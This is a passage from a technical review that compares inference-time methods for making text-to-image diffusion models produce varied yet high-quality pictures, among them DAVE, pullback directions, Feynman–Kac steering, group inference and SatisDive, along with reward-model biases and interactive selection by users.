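Setting α = 0.5 halves the average and leaves the differences between positions unchanged. If the features at two positions are 11 and 9, their average is 10, and they become 6 and 4. The difference is still 2, but it is larger relative to the average, which is now 5. DAVE does this in one block during the first 15–20% of the steps.

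The diagnosis is plausible but not proven. Weakening the average in the early steps changed the layout greatly, while strengthening it changed very little, as one would expect if the average were already holding the layout in place. But many early disturbances change the layout, so this result does not settle the question. The paper also proves a limit on how much later steps can enlarge the remaining differences between seeds. However, that limit grows exponentially with a constant that nobody has measured, so it could be high enough for the differences to recover.

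A user could also get more variety just by lowering the guidance scale, so that is the comparison that matters most. Here precision reflects realism and recall reflects variety:

| Model and prompts | Setting | Precision | Recall | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, ImageNet classes | Ordinary, w = 7 | 0.860 | 0.259 | 0.295 |
| | Ordinary, w = 2 | 0.814 | 0.511 | 0.286 |
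| | DAVE, w = 7 | 0.809 | 0.649 | 0.290 |
| FLUX.1-dev, photo captions | Ordinary, w = 3.5 | 0.809 | 0.221 | 0.304 |
| | Ordinary, w = 2 | 0.829 | 0.293 | 0.301 |
| | DAVE, w = 3.5 | 0.808 | 0.294 | 0.303 |

DAVE is clearly better than a low guidance scale on Stable Diffusion 3.5, but hardly better on FLUX.1-dev with photo captions. The loss of quality can also be larger than in the table. With photo captions on Stable Diffusion 3.5, recall rose from 0.254 to 0.492, but precision fell from 0.821 to 0.692.

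The paper's Vendi scores are harder to trust. For ordinary pictures from Stable Diffusion 3, they rose from 2.54 to 4.19 as the guidance scale went from 3 to 10, although stronger guidance normally makes pictures more alike.

DAVE adds almost no running time or memory use. On Stable Diffusion 3, generating a single picture took 2.20 seconds and 21.0 GB of memory with or without it. But someone first has to find suitable blocks for each model. The choice of block may eventually give users some control over what varies. In Stable Diffusion 3.5, changing blocks 1 to 3 mostly altered colors, and changing block 0 often altered the size of the subject. The pattern was different in FLUX.1-dev.

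### Finding the most sensitive directions

CADS varies the prompt encoding by adding random noise, and many random changes have little effect on the picture. Dehayem Kenfouo, Zweig and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Diverse Sampling through Pullback Directions*, look for the changes with the largest effect. At one denoising step, they search for the direction d that maximizes

|J · d|, with |d| = 1

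where J is a table of how each number in the prompt encoding affects each number in the network's prediction. The full table would be far too large to compute, but the program can find its strongest directions from a limited number of forward and backward calculations. It gives each picture its own direction, at right angles to the others, and uses

cᵢ = c + ρᵢ · g(σ) · dᵢ

as that picture's encoding. The factor g fades to zero during sampling, so the later steps use the original prompt. To set the strength ρᵢ, the program tries several values, estimates the resulting pictures, and chooses the most varied set by DINO distance in which no picture loses more than a fixed amount of CLIP similarity. The network's sensitivity changes as the picture forms, so the program also recalculates the directions along the way.

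The results depended on the model. On SDXL, with 500 captions and five pictures for each, pullback directions gave the most varied sets but the lowest alignment of the methods tested. The Vendi score rose from 4.50 to 4.73 out of 5, compared with 4.63 for CADS, while the CLIP similarity (multiplied by 100) fell from 32.0 to 31.4. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, pullback directions kept more alignment than CADS or TPSO but added less variety. Each method seems to fall at a different point on a similar trade-off between variety and alignment.

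Dehayem Kenfouo and colleagues also tested the method on filling in a masked part of a picture, where it gave the most variety on both models. The gains were small in absolute terms. On SDXL, five pictures counted as 1.19 effective ones instead of 1.15, though they could never differ much because everything outside the masked part was fixed. The paper gives no running times, but the repeated searches for directions and strengths must add noticeably to the running time, and the backward calculations need extra memory.

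### Few steps and closed models

These methods have few steps in which to intervene in a few-step model. The first 20% of a 28-step run is five or six steps, so a program can make several small shifts and let the network adapt to each. In a four-step run, the first step alone is 25% of the process, and it may already settle the layout. If it does, the program has to make the whole change in one shift, with only three steps left to correct any flaws that shift introduces. Any added calculation also takes up a larger share of the running time. Particle guidance, for example, tripled the time on FLUX.2 [klein].

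Changes inside the network are less affected because they can act during the first step. Feature self-guidance worked on FLUX.2 [klein] in four steps, and DAVE raised recall from 0.384 to 0.431 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, with a small loss of precision. Both methods produced smaller gains than they did on some slower models.

None of these methods can be used through a service that returns only finished pictures. Repulsion between latents needs the least access, since the program only has to read and change the unfinished latents between steps. DAVE and feature self-guidance have to change numbers inside a particular block. SAGA and pullback directions have to calculate backwards through the network, which in practice requires having the weights. The owner of a closed model could still offer some of these methods as settings. For example, DAVE's strength is a single number that a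 customer could choose without seeing the network.

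## Generating many pictures and selecting

Anyone who can generate pictures can generate more than they need and keep the good ones. This works even with a closed model that returns only finished pictures, and it is why the Stable Diffusion users interviewed in 2023 made batches of 30 to 50. If a prompt gives an acceptable picture one time in ten, the chance that 30 pictures include at least one is

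1 − 0.9³⁰ = 0.96

Getting a whole set of good pictures is harder than getting one. If half of the pictures are acceptable, all four in a set are acceptable about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). Discarding every set that isn't fully acceptable therefore takes an average of 16 sets, or 64 pictures, to get a good one, while keeping acceptable pictures as they appear takes an average of eight pictures to get four.

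The 96% figure assumes a one-in-ten chance for that prompt. Suppose a model always fails on half of all prompts and succeeds one time in five on the rest. Its average success rate is still one in ten, but 30 pictures will include a good one for only about half of the prompts. So selection can narrow the steerability gap only for prompts that already produce the wanted picture some of the time.

### Letting a score choose

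In best-of-n selection, a program makes n pictures, scores each one with a reward model or an alignment measure, and returns the highest-scoring one. On average, the best of n pictures scores higher than a fraction n/(n + 1) of the pictures the model makes for that prompt. That is 80% for four pictures and 97% for 30, so most of the gain comes from the first few.

A judge model's score will sometimes be wrong. Suppose one picture in ten is acceptable, and the judge approves 90% of the acceptable pictures and 20% of the others. It then approves 27 of every 100 pictures, and nine of those 27 are acceptable. Choosing from the approved pictures raises the user's chance of getting an acceptable one from one in ten to one in three.

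In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) selected pictures with ImageReward, a reward model trained on people's rankings, and then measured alignment separately with GenEval. The table also includes their own Feynman–Kac steering method and versions of the models that other researchers had fine-tuned.

| Model | One picture | Best of four | Feynman–Kac steering, four candidates | Fine-tuned, one picture |
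|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.441 | 0.546 | 0.549 | 0.437 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.448 | 0.524 | 0.546 | 0.467 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.510 | 0.617 | 0.629 | – |
| SDXL | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.649 | 0.581 |

Picking the best of four pictures improved alignment more than fine-tuning did, though it takes about four times as much computation for each picture selected. It scored 0.546, far below the 0.90 or so it would have reached if every picture from Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a 44% chance of being right and ImageReward always ranked a right one first. The gap is presumably because the model almost never produces a right picture for some prompts and because ImageReward sometimes ranks a wrong picture above a right one.

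### Copying promising pictures

Best-of-n finishes every candidate, including those that looked hopeless halfway through. Feynman–Kac steering drops weak candidates early and puts copies of stronger ones in their place. Its aim is to sample pictures with a probability proportional to

p(x) · exp(λ · r(x))

where p(x) is the model's own probability of making picture x, r(x) is the reward, and λ sets how much the reward counts. PAG uses the same rule to choose among prompts.

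In the experiments above, the program began with four candidates and a stochastic sampler of 100 steps. Every 20 steps it estimated the four finished pictures, scored the estimates, and drew four candidates at random from the current ones, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn. Some candidates could therefore be copied and others dropped. Copies start identical, but the sampler adds different noise to each, so they can drift apart. The method is fairly fast because it needs no gradients. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 it took 8.1 seconds, while guiding a single picture with ImageReward's gradient took 20 seconds and barely improved alignment. The resampling method's advantage over best-of-four was small on all four models.

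The copying becomes a problem when the user wants a set of different pictures. Suppose the four estimates have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5, and the program makes four draws, choosing each candidate with a probability proportional to exp(λ · reward). At λ = 10, it chooses the best candidate 85% of the time on each draw, and on all four draws 53% of the time. At λ = 20, it chooses the best candidate on all four draws 93% of the time. Zhai and colleagues prove that if one candidate has the highest reward, the chance that only copies of it remain after a round of copying approaches 1 as λ grows.

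Fresh noise doesn't fully undo this, since the later steps have little influence on layout. In tests with FLUX.1-dev, the average DreamSim distance between the four pictures was 0.663 with ordinary sampling and 0.306 with Feynman–Kac steering. It was below 0.06 with DAS and VASR, two other methods that copy high-reward candidates. DreamSim values differ a good deal between papers, so they are only comparable within the same paper. The loss of variety doesn't matter to someone who wants a single picture, but someone who asked for four gets slight variations of the same one.

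### Choosing a varied set

Group inference selects the set as a whole. Parmar, Patashnik and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Group Inference for Diverse and High-Quality Generation*, start from a large pool of candidates and look for the K pictures with the highest value of

Σ uᵢ + λ · Σ bᵢⱼ

Here uᵢ measures the quality of picture i by its CLIP similarity to the prompt, bᵢⱼ is the DINO distance between pictures i and j, and λ sets the weight given to variety. There are about 10.7 million ways to choose four pictures from 128, so the program uses an optimization solver instead of trying them all.

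Finishing every candidate would be slow, so the program also discards many of them early, based on estimates of their finished pictures. These estimates are good enough for this purpose. After five steps of a many-step model, their scores had a correlation above 0.7 with the final scores, and in few-step models the correlation was above 0.95 after the first step. If the program starts with 64 candidates, halves the pool after each step until four are left, and takes 20 steps in all, it runs the network 64 + 32 + 16 + 8 + 16 · 4 = 184 times. Finishing all 64 would take 1,280 runs, and generating four pictures without selection would take 80.

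Selecting from many candidates increases computation by a much larger factor for a few-step model. Generating four ordinary pictures in four steps each takes only 16 model runs, but running a single step for each of 128 candidates already takes 128. In *T-DIG*'s comparison, group inference added some variety with almost no loss of alignment, but it used between 3.3 and 21.9 times as much computation as ordinary sampling.

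People compared sets of pictures made by group inference with sets made by other methods. On FLUX.1-dev, they found the group-inference set more varied than one from particle guidance 81% of the time, and preferred the quality of its pictures 79% of the time. Against guidance applied only in the middle steps, which needs no extra candidates, they favored group inference just 53% of the time for variety and 58% for quality.

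The program doesn't need a gradient, so users can replace the distance with almost any other. For "a giant neon rose", ordinary sampling gave four red roses in similar poses. Selecting with a distance based on color gave a set with blue, orange and pink roses, and selecting with the DINO distance gave different poses and camera angles. But no distance can add variety that the model doesn't generate. For example, FLUX.1 schnell generated only red cars for "a photo of a Ferrari" and only black-and-white pictures of Albert Einstein.

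Adding quality and variety together also lets one make up for the other, so a poor picture can be selected because it differs from the rest. When Zhai and colleagues ran group inference on FLUX.1-dev with the reward model HPSv3 as the quality score, raising the weight on variety from 0 to 96 increased the DreamSim distance from 0.647 to 0.823. The average reward of the worst picture in each set fell from 9.32 to 8.12, below the 8.60 of ordinary sets.

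### A floor for every picture

SatisDive, the method that Zhai and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is meant to prevent this exchange. Its ideal is a set in which

r(xₖ) ≥ ρ for every picture k, and D ≥ δ

where ρ is the reward floor, D is the variety of the set and δ is the least variety allowed. Above the floor, more reward counts for nothing. They borrow the term "satisficing" from the economist Herbert Simon for this kind of goal, in which good enough is enough.

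The program forms four pictures together and corrects them at several steps along the way, six times in the 28 steps used for FLUX. At each correction it estimates and scores the finished pictures, then sets a cutoff a little below the best score:

τ = highest reward in the set − Δ

Every picture gets a number between 0 and 1 that shows how safely it clears the cutoff:

qₖ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rₖ − τ)/β))

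where β is based on the spread of the rewards. The program then shifts the latents to reduce

J = −Σ log qₖ + log(1 + exp((δ − D)/β′))

The sum is large when some pictures have low rewards. The other term is large when the set is too uniform, and β′ controls how sharply it rises. D is the average distance between the network's features for the two pictures in each pair, with pair i, j weighted by qᵢqⱼ.

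Suppose the rewards are 10, 9.5, 9 and 7, with Δ = 1.5 and β = 1. The cutoff is 8.5, and the values of q are 0.82, 0.73, 0.62 and 0.18. The penalties −log q are 0.20, 0.31, 0.47 and 1.70, so most of the total penalty comes from the weakest picture. The pair of the two best pictures has weight 0.60, while the pair of the best and the worst has weight 0.15. A botched picture therefore adds little to D, even if it looks very different from the others.

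Some pictures still have low rewards despite the corrections, so in the second half of sampling the program replaces those it predicts will stay below the cutoff. It assumes that each remaining correction will raise a picture's reward as much as the last one did. If the last correction raised the reward from 6.8 to 7 and two remain, the forecast is 7.4, which is below the cutoff of 8.5. The program then overwrites that picture's latent with a copy of a randomly chosen one above the cutoff. Fresh noise and the variety term can make the two pictures differ over the remaining steps.

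The cutoff depends on the reward of the best picture in the set, while the floor ρ is fixed. If the best of the four scores only 6, the cutoff is 4.5, and SatisDive accepts a picture with a reward of 5. Zhai and colleagues prove that J leads to the ideal set in the limiting case where the cutoff equals the floor and β and β′ shrink to zero. The actual program makes a few corrections at ordinary values of β, so the proof does not cover it.

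### What SatisDive gained

The tests used 499 prompts from Pick-a-Pic and set the floor at the median reward of each image model's ordinary pictures, so half of those pictures pass by definition. For FLUX.1-dev, the reward model was HPSv3 and the floor was 9.66. For SANA-1.6B, a smaller open model, the reward model was ImageReward and the floor was 1.19.

| Model and method | Worst picture's reward | Pictures above the floor | DreamSim distance |
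|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev, ordinary sampling | 8.60 | 50.0% | 0.663 |
| with Feynman–Kac steering | 9.54 | 57.0% | 0.306 |
| with DAS | 10.06 | 61.2% | 0.059 |
| with SatisDive | 9.39 | 55.2% | 0.555 |
| with group inference, reward only | 9.32 | 59.2% | 0.647 |
| SANA-1.6B, ordinary sampling | 0.41 | 50.0% | 0.706 |
| with Feynman–Kac steering | 1.06 | 62.5% | 0.254 |
| with DAS | 1.10 | 59.9% | 0.016 |
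| with SatisDive (Δ = 0.3) | 1.29 | 73.5% | 0.591 |

Changing Δ trades reward against variety, as changing λ does for Feynman–Kac steering. At equal DreamSim distance, SatisDive's worst picture scored higher than Feynman–Kac steering's throughout the range that the two methods share, by up to 0.43 on FLUX and 0.70 on SANA. On SANA, SatisDive also beat the copying methods on reward and kept most of the model's variety. On FLUX, 45% of SatisDive's pictures still fell below the floor.

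Group inference does surprisingly well in this comparison. With no weight on variety, it looks for the four highest-reward pictures among 128 candidates. On FLUX, its worst picture was about as good as SatisDive's, more of its pictures cleared the floor, and the set was more varied. Selecting for reward evidently doesn't have to destroy variety, as long as the program picks different pictures instead of copying one. But group inference needed 340 runs of the network to produce four pictures, compared with at most 200 for SatisDive and 112 for ordinary sampling.

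SatisDive's gain on FLUX seems to come almost entirely from the late copying. Without it, the worst picture scored 8.58 and 50% of the pictures cleared the floor, which is no better than ordinary sampling. Removing the variety term lowered the DreamSim distance only from 0.56 to 0.54. The advantage over Feynman–Kac steering may therefore come mostly from copying late and replacing only failing pictures. The finished copies still resemble their originals, with an average distance of 0.195 between them. The corrections contributed more on Stable Diffusion 1.5, where 64% of the pictures cleared the floor even without copying.

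It is also unclear how much better the pictures would look to a person, because all of these rewards come from the reward model that the program was optimizing. On FLUX, the scores from two other reward models hardly changed. ImageReward rose from 1.02 to 1.04 and PickScore from 22.28 to 22.32. SatisDive took 60.8 seconds to make four pictures, compared with 22.5 for ordinary sampling, and used two large GPUs.

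### What the frontier theorem assumes

Zhai and colleagues also prove a theorem about the best possible trade-off between reward and variety. For each reward floor ρ, they consider the model's distribution of pictures for a prompt, with those below ρ removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. The theorem states that these distributions form the frontier, meaning that no other distribution over pictures the model can make has a higher guaranteed reward without less variety, or more variety without a lower guarantee.

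The proof assumes that removing possible pictures never raises variety, and always lowers it if those pictures had any real chance of appearing. For a given floor, the distribution described above keeps every picture the floor permits, so no other distribution that meets the floor can be more varied. Raising the floor removes more pictures, which lowers variety.

The experiments measure variety by the average distance between pictures, which can violate this assumption. Suppose a model makes three equally likely pictures, at the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line. Two independent pictures are then 8/9 apart on average. If the middle picture is removed, the average distance rises to 1. The middle picture might be a botched mixture of a sitting cat and a sleeping cat, with a lower reward than either. A higher floor would then remove it and increase both the guaranteed reward and the variety, so the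 distribution with the lower floor was not on the frontier.

The assumption also implies that variety depends only on which pictures are possible, not on how likely each one is. A model that draws a sitting cat 99.9% of the time and a sleeping cat 0.1% of the time would count as being as varied as one that draws each half the time. The Vendi score doesn't work this way either, but a simple count of possible pictures does. For that count, the theorem means only that a stricter floor leaves fewer pictures to choose from. Zhai and colleagues state the assumption openly and treat the trade-off in DreamSim distance as an empirical question. The measured advantage over Feynman–Kac steering is still valid, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

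### When the score has the wrong taste

All of these methods depend on a score, and optimizing it hard enough can make it meaningless. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS got 84% of its pictures above the ImageReward floor, the highest share of any method tested. But on another score, HPSv3, they averaged −4.01, compared with 5.77 for ordinary pictures.

Reward models also consistently score some kinds of pictures higher than others. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were generated, but half were real photographs. They tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when both faces were real and the instructions asked about image quality. The tendency was stronger when the instructions asked about aesthetic preference.

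Reward models learn from rankings like these. When Mannering and colleagues edited 40 attributes of faces one at a time, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score in four of the five reward models they tested, including PickScore and HPSv3. They then optimized the starting noise for "a photo of an unattractive face" with HPSv2.1 as the reward. PixArt-α, an open model, followed the prompt before optimization, when a classifier estimated attractiveness at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Optimization raised the estimate to 0.87. Best-of-n would also favor attractive faces, but less strongly, because it only chooses among pictures the model makes anyway.

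This bias can be reduced if someone knows to look for it. Mannering and colleagues adjusted the scores for each face's estimated attractiveness, which cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 from 0.33 to 0.09 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Such a correction needs a separate detector for every bias, and it would have to be switched off when the prompt specifies an attractive face.

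A general preference for polish is harder to isolate. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote prompts that asked for unattractive qualities such as poor lighting, clutter or noise. In one example, HPSv3 scored a picture that followed such a prompt at 0.17 and a clean one that ignored it at 11.56, so a best-of-two program would have returned the picture the user didn't ask for. They also report that HPSv3 scores Edvard Munch's *The Scream* at 5.23, while polished AI pictures typically get 10 to 15. One painting is weak evidence, and scores vary with the prompt, but its score is well below the minimum of 9.66 in the FLUX tests.

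The training data may help explain this. HPSv3 learned only from pairs of pictures for which confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. That filter is sensible for learning what a blurred or broken picture looks like, but as Guo and colleagues point out, it discards the pairs on which people disagree, where individual taste would show up. Using the score only to reject obvious failures should therefore do less harm than always selecting the highest-scoring picture.

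### Letting people pick

People can choose among pictures without expressing their taste as a score or in words. Vafa and colleagues tested this with 500 participants and Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each participant saw a goal picture and wrote a prompt. Some then rewrote the prompt to get closer to the goal. Others kept their original prompt and, in each round, chose among their current picture and two variations of it. Everyone had five attempts.

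To make a variation, the program added random changes to the starting noise and the prompt encoding. Changes that are too large lose what the user likes, and changes that are too small make no progress. Vafa and colleagues used reinforcement learning to learn a rule for choosing the size, based on the round and on whether the user had just accepted a variation or kept their current picture. They trained this rule, which never had access to the goal, on simulated users who always picked the variation closest to the goal, as measured by DreamSim.

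The goals were either abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe, or pictures made from ordinary captions. The table shows how often the last picture was closer to the goal than the first, and the average gain in DreamSim similarity.

| Method | Captions: improved | Captions: average gain | Tiles: improved | Tiles: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7% | 0.025 | 56.2% | 0.029 |
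| Picking, random variations | 62.0% | 0.040 | 66.8% | 0.053 |
| Picking, learned step size | 74.2% | 0.053 | 70.7% | 0.072 |

Picking with the learned step size was clearly better than rewriting. How much the learning added is less certain. The margins of error are several percentage points, so the difference from random variations could be partly chance, especially for the tiles.

The comparison also favored the pickers because they could keep their current picture whenever both suggestions were worse. People who rewrote their prompts got a new picture each time, and it counted even if an earlier one had been closer. This difference would help the pickers even if pictures were no easier to use than words. Letting the prompt writers return to their best picture would make the test fairer and would probably narrow the gap.

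As in the reproduction test, participants could see the goal. Someone with only a vague idea of what they want may still recognize a good picture. Two suggestions that look alike offer little choice, so even people who choose by eye depend on the program to make the variations differ.
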